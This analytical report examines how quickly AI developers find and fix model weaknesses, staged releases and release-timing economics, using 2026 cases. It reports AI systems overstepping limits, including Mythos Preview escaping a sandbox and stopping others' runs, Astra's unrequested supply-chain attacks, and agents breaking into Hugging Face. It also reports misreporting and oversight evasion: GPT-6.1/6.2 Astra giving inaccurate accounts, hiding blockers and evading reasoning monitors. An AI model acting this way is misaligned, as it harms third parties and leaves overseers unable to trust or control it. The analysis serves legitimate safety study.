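A developer fixes a weakness while the model is still its newest if the discovery lag plus the fix lag is shorter than the time to replacement. If the sum is longer than that but shorter than the time to retirement, the developer fixes a model it has already replaced. If the sum is longer than both, the developer retires the model without fixing the weakness.

The table applies lags from other cases to GPT-5.5's dates. Two rows need assumptions. The slow repair row assumes a finding on day 30 and a repair that takes 119 days, the longest yearly median in the Zero Day Initiative's notices on ordinary software. The row for the break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 uses the actual discovery lag but takes the fix lag from the Fable 5 case.

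| Lags taken from | Discovery lag | Fix lag | Day of the repair | What this would have meant for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery by GPT-4o | 3 days | 2 days | 5 | 72 days before GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Bypass of Claude Fable 5 | 2 days | At most 19 days | 21 | 56 days before GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Slow software repair | 30 days | 119 days | 149 | 72 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, 25 days before GPT-5.5 left ChatGPT |
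| Break-in by early Opus 4.6 | At least 177 days | 19 days | 196 | After GPT-5.5 left ChatGPT, but while it was still in the API |

With a fix lag of 19 days, testers would have had until day 58 after GPT-5.5's release to find a weakness that OpenAI could repair before GPT-5.6 Sol came out. With a fix lag of 119 days, they would have had to find it at least 42 days before GPT-5.5's release. The longest disclosed access window for a single named tester is 28 days, so an outside tester with a window that long could not have found it in time. OpenAI's staff could have, if they had tested an earlier checkpoint.

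Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.6 when it found the break-in. Opus 4.7 came out 70 days after Opus 4.6, and at least 107 more days passed before Anthropic found the break-in. By then it had also released Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

We don't know how often models are retired before their weaknesses are fixed, because the published repair times aren't a representative sample. If a developer retires a hosted model with a weakness unfixed, the shutdown ends the exposure only once the developer has withdrawn the model from every product and nobody has a private arrangement to keep it.

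### Open-weight models never fully retire

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and endoflife.date still lists it as active. A shutdown date would not affect copies people have already downloaded.

Open-weight developers also replace their models quickly. In Epoch's data, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, Kimi K2.6 83 days later, and the programming model Kimi K2.7 Code 53 days after that. If K2.6 fixed a weakness in K2.5, existing copies of K2.5 would still keep that weakness indefinitely.

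Attackers may lose interest in an old model once a more capable one is free to download, which would make the old model's weaknesses less important over time. A developer can't count on this, because an attacker may prefer a model that is easy to misuse and capable enough. The developer also can't measure how many people still use an old version offline, so it can't tell when the exposure ends.

### Does the successor have the same weakness?

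In October 2026, OpenAI updated the GPT-6 version used by people on its free and cheapest plans to reduce "overly flattering language", eighteen months after withdrawing a GPT-4o update because it flattered users. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement how strong the flattery was, and it may have been much milder than GPT-4o's. But several generations of new models had not permanently fixed the problem. The main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers did not get the update.

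Repeating the same test on an old and a new model gives better evidence than such an announcement. The table includes two simulations in which models could take harmful actions nobody had asked for, and OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful actions in Anthropic's simulation | Mythos 5: roughly 80% of runs | Mythos 5.1: about 30% |
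| Unrequested supply-chain attacks in UK AISI's simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3% of runs | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% |
| Requests not refused in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests | GPT-5.6 Sol: 41% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |

In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 30% of runs, down from 80% for Mythos 5. This is a large improvement, but Mythos 5.1 still seems to have inherited the weakness in a milder form. The rates don't predict behaviour in real use, and Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in only 21% of runs in UK AISI's July test, which used different scenarios and counted different actions. The fall between the two models is therefore more informative than either rate alone. In September, Ticong reported that a separate Anthropic review of the UK AISI transcripts was still pending.

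In UK AISI's simulation, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks on targets outside its assignment more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks tamper with software that other people will install. The Next Web reports that UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, so the rates don't measure how the released product would behave for customers.

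The number of runs also affects how precise these percentages are. If UK AISI had run each model 48 times, for instance, they would correspond to 3 and 14 attacks. That difference would be unlikely to arise by chance, but neither rate would be precise. A successful attack also depends on both a model's tendency to attack and its skill. Astra is more capable, so it may have completed attacks that GPT-5.6 Sol would have attempted but failed to complete.

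Astra did much worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in UK AISI's simulation but much better in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. The jailbreak tests measure whether a model refuses requests for help with hacking, while the simulation measures what it does when nobody has asked for an attack. A developer can improve one without improving the other, so these results don't show which model is safer overall.

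Related models released on the same day can share weaknesses too. A tendency found in Claude Fable 5.1 probably exists in Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model, although a jailbreak may work on only one of them.

### What a finding about an old model is worth

One could argue that a finding becomes worthless when the developer replaces the model, because the new one may behave very differently. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* quotes OpenAI's reported gains of between 5.8 and 15.1 percentage points on four benchmarks from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, a span of 77 days. The simulations show that a measured failure rate can change even more.

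Findings about a model can still be useful after it is replaced. In the *Half-Lives* audit, 35 of the 40 records tested at least one model family that already had a successor when the research appeared. Those results still hold for the models tested, which may still be on sale. A weakness found in GPT-5.5 today, for example, affects current API customers.

The audit also suggests that some findings become outdated faster than others, though it hasn't tested how quickly each kind does. A single release can make scores, rankings and refusal rates outdated. The way a model fails may persist even when the failure rate changes, and findings about how people use AI often last longer still. The results above fit this proposal, since Mythos 5.1 still took the kind of action that Mythos 5 took, but at a different rate.

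The number of days since a model's release is a poor guide to how far a finding about it still applies. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4 Turbo 200 days after GPT-4, but it released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models within 200 days of GPT-5.5.

Before anyone has tested a new model, its predecessor's record may be the best evidence outsiders have. OpenAI's replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than the previous model's rates, so those rates are a reasonable first guess for ordinary misbehaviour in chat.

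The old rate would have been a worse guess in the two simulations. It would have overestimated Mythos 5.1's rate by a factor of about 2.7. For Astra, the old rate was GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3%, which would have been too low by a factor of 4.6. The underestimate is the more dangerous mistake because it could lead a company to let Astra work unsupervised when it shouldn't.

A test stays useful longer than the result it produces. After its July incident, UK AISI apparently tested other models for the same behaviour. It published its results for Astra on 28 September, 62 days after the July alert and 25 days after Astra's release. UK AISI had tested a pre-release version, so OpenAI may have known the results before its customers did.

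## Does releasing a model in stages bring findings forward?

A staged release can reveal a weakness before most people have the model. Each stage adds real use, which gives the model more chances to fail, while limiting how many people a failure can affect. Anthropic's own use of Claude Mythos Preview before announcing it was the clearest case in 2026 of one stage changing the next.

### How a small stage limits the damage

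Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 uses. The developer gives it to 1,000 preview users, who each use it 10 times a day for 14 days. That makes 140,000 uses, with an average of 1.4 failures and a 75% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99999^140,000). If the developer then releases the model to 100 million people who use it just as often, it fails about 10,000 times a day.

If the developer fully released the model on the first day, at a billion uses a day, the first failure would come after about nine seconds on average, compared with ten days in the preview. But the model would keep failing until the developer fixed the weakness. If the fix took 19 days, the upper estimate for the Fable 5 bypass, the model would fail about two more times in the preview and about 190,000 more times after a full release.

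This calculation assumes that somebody recognises every failure and tells the developer, that preview users behave like the public, and that each use is independent of the others. If people report only one failure in ten, the chance that the developer learns of at least one during the preview falls from 75% to 13%. It falls just as far if preview users encounter the failure a tenth as often as the public, for instance because they do different work. If both are true, the chance is 1.4%.

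Rarer failures need larger stages. The table uses the original assumptions.

| People with access | Uses in 14 days | Expected failures at a rate of 1 in 100,000 | Chance of at least one failure at a rate of 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 140,000 | 1.4 | 1.4% |
| 100,000 | 14 million | 140 | 75% |
| 100 million | 14 billion | 140,000 | Practically 100% |

An intermediate stage is therefore worth having even after a preview without failures. It also limits the damage when the preview misses the more common failure, as it does one time in four. That failure would then occur about 140 times in the intermediate stage, instead of 140,000 times in the first two weeks of a general release.

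### GPT-2 came out in four sizes

OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 was an early and much-debated staged release. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but at first held back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the four stages.

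| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement of GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help others build detectors and study bias |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a detector |

These stages differed in the size of the model. Anyone could download each version once it was released, so OpenAI could not withdraw it. The smaller versions served as stand-ins for the larger ones. OpenAI also arranged for four research partners, including Cornell University and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, to study misuse, detection and bias.

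OpenAI watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse but no direct cases of it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little technical understanding. OpenAI concluded that less skilled people posed a less immediate threat than it had thought, but warned that it could easily miss what criminal groups or states were doing.

The Cornell researchers asked people to rate fake news articles selected from the models' best outputs. Readers found articles from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and articles from the two larger versions credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the rate for real *New York Times* articles. This helped with the final release decision because it suggested that the largest version would be little more dangerous than the one already public.

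Testing a smaller version of a model can also mislead evaluators about the larger one. OpenAI's simple detector classified 88% of text samples correctly when the smallest version of GPT-2 had written the artificial ones, but only 74% when the largest version had. Someone who had tested only the smallest version, released in February, would have overestimated how easy GPT-2's output was to detect. OpenAI later built a detector that was right about 95% of the time with the largest version.

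The findings made OpenAI more confident about continuing, and none appears to have held back a stage. Meanwhile, others were copying the work, including students at Brown University, who published a similar model partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concede that secrecy was no longer workable once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released a smaller version.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) later placed staged release on a scale of six degrees of access: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through an API, downloadable and fully open. More openness makes outside research easier and control harder. The time between stages is for research and for watching what malicious users do. It has no standard length, but substantial research generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

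A stage limits the damage only while the developer controls access. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days later. Approved users of a hosted model can also share their logins or screens. Solaiman still considers such limits useful because they make sharing harder, and a developer that hosts the model can withdraw access.

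### The limited releases of 2026

Developers now usually stage a release by how many people have access or by what each group may do with the model. In the table, internal deployment counts as the first stage of Mythos Preview, the model whose internal deployment is best documented.

| Model and stage | Who had access | Length | Did a published finding change the next stage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, internal use | Anthropic's staff and some outside pilot users | 42 days from 24 February | Yes, Anthropic adjusted the training |
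| Claude Mythos Preview, first partners | About 50 organisations | 56 days from 7 April | None known about the model's own weaknesses |
| Claude Mythos Preview, wider group | About 150 more organisations | From 2 June | None known |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, preview | A limited group of customers | About two weeks, until 9 July | None known |
| GPT-6 Astra, first customers | A limited set of organisations | Planned to last days, from 3 September | None known |
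| Gemini 4 Argon, first access | A restricted group | From 30 September, length unclear | None known |

Anthropic's tests before the April announcement had shown that Mythos Preview could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic therefore withheld the model from the public and offered it, for cybersecurity only, to organisations that maintain important software. It named Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the launch partners of this programme, Project Glasswing. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts this decision with OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 as a general precaution because it didn't know what the model would do.

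The limited stage mainly gave defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in their software with the model's help. Anthropic used what it learned from the partners to decide how to expand the programme, but the announcement mentions no weakness that they found in the model itself.

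Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* (Harvey, 2026) describes it as the first Mythos-class model that ordinary customers could use. Two days after the release, Amazon told the US government about a way past the model's safeguards. Amazon's cloud division had been a Glasswing partner for nine weeks when Fable came out. But a preview tests only the configuration that its users have. Partners used Mythos Preview for the kind of security work that Fable's classifiers restrict, so even months of partner use could not have tested those classifiers.

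After the government suspended both Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, Anthropic restored them in stages. Mythos 5 returned to a set of US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted its controls. This time a finding did delay the next stage, because Anthropic needed the government's agreement to proceed. But according to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If so, the original weakness may have been a poor reason to stop the release, as Anthropic had argued.

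The government also restricted the public release of GPT-5.6, according to the blog post *Beware delaying public deployment*. METR reported on 26 June, around the start of the preview, that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated frequently. OpenAI made the model generally available 13 days later. Readers had time to consider this finding, but there is no public sign that it changed the product.

OpenAI staged access to GPT-6 Astra by customer and by function. Axios reported in September that paying customers would get access within days of the first organisations, while only a small group of testers would have the full cyber functions. OpenAI limited these functions because it had found before release that Astra's hacking ability could reach the critical level. UK AISI's results on unrequested attacks appeared 25 days after the first customers got access, probably too late for most customers in the next stage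 to consider them before they started using the model.

Business Today reported that Google, too, restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon. It is unclear what Google learned from that stage.

### What Anthropic's staff found first

A model's first real users are usually the developer's staff. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues at the think tank IAPS note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. They describe internal use as a period of weeks or months in which companies test and improve a model. Internal use is therefore a stage in the same sense as a customer preview, even if nobody outside the company knows about it.

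Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the model had improved so much during training that Anthropic, for the first time, held it back from widespread internal use for a 24-hour review. A small group ran about a dozen kinds of checks, including simulated conversations, attempts to make the model steal its own weights, and a replay of a week of staff requests. They found no sign that the model was pursuing hidden aims, and Anthropic released the model to staff on 24 February.

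The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single test run, and it stopped every user's similar runs, despite warnings to be careful. In another, it published internal code on a public website, which the user had not wanted. In a behavioural test, the model broke out of a secured computer as a simulated user had told it to, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked.

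Some versions also tried to hide rule-breaking. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases in fewer than one in a million Claude Code records, too few for a test of ordinary size to catch reliably. Anthropic also says that its automated tests struggle to imitate very long working sessions, where the worst behaviour tended to occur, and that having one day for review encouraged testers to focus on the most obvious failures.

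Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response to incidents during internal use. Nearly all of them, including the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model, and the company saw no comparably severe misbehaviour in the final one. The incidents still led it to warn the Glasswing partners, who received the model next, not to use it where a reckless action could do harm that was hard to reverse.

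This is good evidence that real use reveals things that tests miss, but Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it gave them to staff. It eventually judged the risk manageable, but a more capable model could do serious damage before anyone had learned enough to adjust its training.

An internal stage can also be less protected than the public product. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters in September that companies often run models internally without their safeguards or much prior testing (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He said this may have contributed to recent incidents, though he didn't name one. OpenAI has acknowledged that it deliberately left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. If developers use models internally in a different configuration from the one they test for release,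 the published results don't describe the conditions or risks of internal use.

### Is public release the wrong deadline?

Some evaluators argue that tests timed to public release come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that testing before sale suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users. But a powerful AI model can harm outsiders while it is still inside the company.

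METR describes three ways this could happen. Thieves could steal the model's weights, or an employee could misuse the model. The model could also pursue aims that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers, perhaps even during training. Testing that starts after staff have begun to use the model can't prevent harm done before then. Releasing in stages helps even less against theft, because withdrawing a model stops its users from misusing it, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as the company has them.

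METR therefore recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and try to forecast capabilities before training. It also wants them to secure the weights, monitor internal use and disclose how they handle these risks. It still considers tests before release necessary to prevent harm by customers.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, put the case more strongly after the Hugging Face incident, writing in a post quoted by Axios that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He expects a smart model with bad aims to cause harm as early as training or internal tests. A year earlier, he had argued with Stix, Pistillo and other colleagues in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that develop them, which makes internal deployment a key source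 of both benefits and risks.

Apollo would gain work from earlier testing, but the events of 2026 support much of its argument for it. The Hugging Face incident and the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview both occurred outside ordinary customer use. The argument is weaker for safeguards that exist mainly to stop misuse by customers. The Fable 5 bypass, for example, had to be found before the public release, but not before Anthropic's staff began working with the model. Developers therefore need findings about a model's tendencies before internal use begins, but findings about a product's safeguards only before customers who might attack them get access.

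An earlier deadline can also be combined with a quicker public release. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a developer shouldn't delay the public release unless it also slows development and internal use. Delaying only the public release lets the company's own models pull further ahead of those everyone else can examine. The author is most worried that a company will use a dangerous model to build its successor. By the time the company decides whether to release the successor publicly, it may be too late to intervene. The author also argues that public access would help society understand what AI can do and help researchers study it, and that a limited release to selected partners would miss most of these benefits.

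The author would have released Mythos soon after its training, but concedes that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term and that public models help competitors speed up their own AI research. The case for early release depends largely on how likely we think it is that AI will soon automate AI research and escape control. If Anthropic had released the first version of Mythos Preview that it gave to staff, the public would have had a model without the training changes that the incidents prompted. More people would have observed that version, but it would also have had many more opportunities to do damage.

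### When a stage is only a delay

Preview users are rarely the people a developer worries will misuse a model. Glasswing partners have to meet security requirements and agree to use the model for defence, so they have little reason to misuse it. A weakness that appears only under attack could therefore stay hidden throughout the preview unless red-teamers attack the model. In the worked example, the chance of preview users finding such a weakness would be close to zero whether there were 1,000 of them or 100,000.

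Letting the developer alone choose the preview users can also suppress criticism. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board to decide who gets early access. This could bring in a wider range of uses, and auditors would have less reason to fear losing access after an unflattering report. According to the paper, a staged release may still miss some of the ways people will use a model.

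Competition gives developers a reason to shorten a stage. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. Once that happens, holding back one model protects people much less. If the developer in the worked example cut its preview from 14 days to 3, the chance of seeing a failure would fall from 75% to 26%. Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, while OpenAI planned to wait only days between giving Astra to its first customers and giving it to the next group. These gaps don't prove that competition set the length of either stage.

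Each stage also needs a rule for when it ends. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release of Mythos-level capabilities would require highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had yet developed. Fable 5 came out seven days later. The 2 June announcement didn't specify a test that the safeguards would have to pass, so outsiders could not tell whether Fable 5 met the condition.

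The worked example shows how demanding a real rule could be. Suppose the preview ends after 140,000 uses without a failure. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be about 2 in 100,000, or roughly 21,000 failures a day among 100 million users. That rate may be acceptable for rude answers but not for break-ins. If the developer wanted to risk at most ten failures in the next stage, that stage could be only about 3.3 times as large as the preview. If it judged each 14-day stage on its own, it would need ten stages, or 20 weeks, before it could open the model to 100 million people. That is almost twice the median time between OpenAI's recent flagship releases.

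A developer can shorten this schedule by using targeted tests or by accepting a larger number of less serious failures. Either way, it has to decide before the stage begins which failures would stop the release and who has the authority to stop it. Anthropic's 24-hour review came closer to this than most of the customer previews, because staff could not widely use the model until research leaders had read the findings and lifted the block. The review still failed to catch the behaviour that caused the later incidents, because it had not tested the model enough in long working sessions.

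## When does it pay to release first and fix later?

Every extra week of testing delays a model for everyone waiting to use it. At some point, the delay does more harm than the faults that further testing would catch, and it becomes better to release the model and fix the remaining faults afterwards. Software researchers have been calculating that point since about 1980.

### The cheapest day to release

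The calculation usually starts from a model of testing that Goel and Okumoto published in 1979. *Modeling Software Release Time and Software Patch Release Time* explains that they treated fault discovery as a random process whose rate changes over time. By day t, testers can expect to have found a(1 − e^(−bt)) faults, where a is the number of faults at the start and b is the daily rate at which testers find those that remain. Testers find faults more slowly over time because fewer remain.

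Suppose a fault found after release costs c more than one found before, and each day of waiting costs w. If the developer releases on day T, ae^(−bT) faults remain, so the total cost is ace^(−bT) + wT. This is lowest when another day of testing would save exactly as much as it costs, which gives

T = (1/b) ln(abc/w).

If abc is no greater than w, even the first day of testing loses more than it saves, and the developer should release immediately.

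The numbers in the table are invented. The program starts with 100 faults, and testers find about a tenth of the remaining faults each day (b = 0.1).

| Case | Extra cost of a late fault (c) | Cost of a day's wait (w) | Cheapest testing time | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 20 | 16 days | 20 |
| Late faults do more damage | 100 | 20 | 39 days | 2 |
| A rival is about to launch | 10 | 80 | 2 days | 80 |

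In the starting case, 20 faults are left on day 16. Testers would find about two of them the next day, saving 20, which equals the cost of waiting that day. When a rival's launch makes waiting four times as expensive, the developer saves money by cutting testing from 16 days to two, even though the program is no better than before.

The number of faults left on the cheapest release day is w/(bc), however many there were at the start. A program that started with 200 faults would need 23 days of testing and would also go out with 20 left. But a developer that wrongly believed the program had started with 100 would stop testing on day 16 and release it with 40 left.

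### Cheap patches and large markets

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) presents an economic model of a software company that can release a buggy product early and invest in patching it later. The investment is a fixed cost, because the company can send a finished patch to each additional customer for almost nothing. In the model, a larger market gives the company a stronger incentive to release early with more bugs and patch them afterwards.

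The release-time formula can illustrate this, although their model is more elaborate. Suppose the extra cost of 10 for a late fault consists of 8 for writing the patch and 2 for the trouble customers have in the meantime. If the market becomes four times as large, a day's wait costs 80 instead of 20, and the customers' trouble costs 8 instead of 2. The patch still costs 8, so c rises only to 16. The cheapest testing time falls from 16 days to seven, leaving 50 faults. For a carmaker that had to repair every car separately, c would rise to 40, and the best testing time would stay at 16 days.

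Arora and colleagues found that a monopolist releases software later than would be best for society, and with fewer bugs, so it doesn't follow from the above that software companies release too early. Their finding fits the effect of market size. A monopolist keeps its price up by selling to fewer people, so it has fewer customers to benefit from an early release and to spread the cost of patches over.

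In a 2003 version of the paper, Arora and colleagues added a competitor to their model. The company whose product offers customers more value then always releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but the company invests more in patching them. The AI market is closer to this case than to a monopoly, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers. A buggy early release therefore isn't proof of carelessness, provided that the company does repair the product and the people harmed in the meantime are the customers who benefit from getting it sooner.

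### What changes with AI

The formula assumes that a system has a fixed number of faults, so each repair leaves fewer to find. That may not be true of jailbreaks, since UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. If the next jailbreak were always as easy to find as the last, repairing the known ones wouldn't make later ones rarer, and under the formula there would be no reason to test for them. But better safeguards have made some jailbreaks slower to find.

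Faults also differ enormously in the harm they do. If one of the 100 faults in the starting case would cost 10,000 instead of 10, there is a 20% chance that testers haven't found it by day 16. Its expected cost is then 2,000, about ten times that of all the other remaining faults together, and the testing time with the lowest total cost rises to 40 days. This still assumes that the severe fault is as easy to find as the others. If testers have only about a 1% chance of finding it each day, there is a 67% chance that it will still be there on day 40. A test designed to look for that particular fault is then a much better defence than extra days of testing.

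The formula also assumes that a fault stays fixed, but training a new model can undo earlier progress. OpenAI therefore tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, still lost some resistance to jailbreaks, and OpenAI had to make the model refuse more high-risk requests before release.

Patches also take more work than they appear to. Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026) reports that major technical and security incidents inside Meta rose 40% in a year because of AI-written code and problems with agents, and that the time staff spent dealing with them rose 70%. These figures cover the whole company, but engineers handling incidents can't spend that time testing the next product.

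The argument that a developer can release first and patch easily later largely fails for an open-weight model, because the developer can't patch the copies people already have. The developer should therefore use a much higher value for c and test the model for longer than if it hosted the same model on its own servers.

Some harm can't be repaired by a later patch, such as the theft of private data or a death. A developer that waits can still release the model later, but it can't undo this kind of harm once it has happened. When nobody knows how likely the harm is, this is a reason to wait longer than a simple average of the possible losses would suggest.

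The company choosing the release date may bear only part of the cost. Suppose a late fault costs society 100, of which the developer bears 10. The developer releases after 16 days, at a total cost to society of about 2,320. Waiting 39 days would have reduced that to about 980. The monopolist in Arora and colleagues' paper waits too long, but costs that fall on outsiders encourage earlier release. Hugging Face, for example, wasn't taking part in the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

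Legal liability can make a company take these costs into account. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a post of 15 September that AI companies "face significant liability if their models cause harm" and so have a strong incentive to prevent it. ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces the post. However, the terms of service for Muse, Meta's AI agent, hold users responsible for what the agent does, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. If courts accept such terms, Meta's liability is too small to create the strong incentive Zuckerberg describes.

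### The case for an early release

Some faults appear only in real use, so delaying the release doesn't help find them. Suppose testing can't find 30 of the 100 faults in the starting case. The formula then applies to the other 70, and the cheapest testing time falls from 16 days to about 12 and a half, even though the program is released with 50 faults instead of 20. A developer in this position learns more from a small release than from another week of the same tests, as long as it can repair the remaining faults.

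Delaying a release also delays its benefits. One Meta employee who tested Muse before its launch found it so useful for arranging travel that it became "the third participant" on a honeymoon, according to Khaleej Times. More seriously, if Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview to itself, attackers could have exploited some of the flaws that its partners used the model to find in their own software.

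How much customers lose from a delay depends on what they can use instead. They go without the ability entirely if a developer delays its first model that can find such flaws, but if it delays its third version in a year, they miss only the improvement over the second. Many releases in 2026 were updates of this kind, so customers would have lost less from a few more weeks of testing than the excitement around a launch suggests. The developer may still lose a great deal if a rival attracts those customers in the meantime.

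### Decisions to wait in 2026

OpenAI and Meta both delayed or cancelled work on safety grounds in 2026.

| Decision | Reason | When the finding arrived | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta delays its agent Muse | Security, in general terms | By April | About five months, until 8 September |
| OpenAI holds back work on its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | From 20 July, before Astra's release | Two weeks for some training, until 28 August for the largest planned run |
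| OpenAI pauses training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training got around its internet restrictions | 20 September, 15 minutes after the event | Not stated, but training had resumed by mid-November |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorised actions in internal tests | By 28 September, before a planned October release | 50 days until GPT-6.2 Astra |

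The table includes only decisions that companies made public. A developer that finds a problem and releases the model anyway has little reason to announce it, so the table can't show how often findings lead to a delay.

In August, OpenAI used the time to add safeguards to GPT-6 Astra. It trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and to respect safety restrictions, and added monitoring that can stop actions that may be unauthorised. OpenAI says later tests showed that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, the break-in was more a reason to change how OpenAI tested models internally than to keep them from customers. Astra's hacking ability was a better reason to delay the release, because customers could have misused it.

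OpenAI needed nine days to connect the July break-in to its own agents, but it discovered the incident that preceded the September pause much faster. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

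### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

That incident involved a different agent from GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled for other reasons. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond its assigned tasks without asking. OpenAI hasn't said when it first saw this behavior, but it announced the cancellation on 28 September, before any customer was due to have the model.

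The decision to wait fits the release-time formula well. GPT-6 Astra had been out for only 25 days, so customers already had a recent model and lost little by waiting. The faults would have been hard to fix after release because they were tendencies of the model itself, which a new classifier may not catch.

The way the faults arose fits the formula less well. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its permissions. In the formula, removing one fault leaves the others unchanged, but here progress on one fault may have made another worse. More days of testing would have revealed that conflict without resolving it.

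OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to OpenAI's summary of the results, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this problem, called "blocker deception". The wait apparently brought unauthorised actions back to roughly the level of the model already on sale, while some of the trouble with honest reporting remained. The summary compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, not with the cancelled version, so it doesn't show how much the extra 50 days achieved.

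GPT-6 Astra is also a modest baseline. OpenAI described it as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but it did much worse than Sol in UK AISI's simulation. Waiting for a new model to fix faults means accepting new ones too. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both problems make the next evaluation harder to trust.

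Bloomberg notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, when OpenAI had a strong commercial reason not to delay further. No published evidence shows that this affected the release date.

### Muse after a five-month delay

Muse is an agent that can send emails, book travel and make payments through a person's own accounts. Vishal Shah, who runs Meta's AI products, said the company had delayed Muse in April to make it more secure, and that the extra work had brought it to "the minimum bar" for release, according to Khaleej Times. If Meta's testers had found a tenth of the remaining faults every day, as in the worked example, almost none would have been left after five months. But in the week of the launch, employees were still reporting serious flaws, including a case in which the agent got around its restrictions and exposed a person's private iCloud photos. Either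 the faults were much harder to find than in the example, or changes to the product kept adding new ones.

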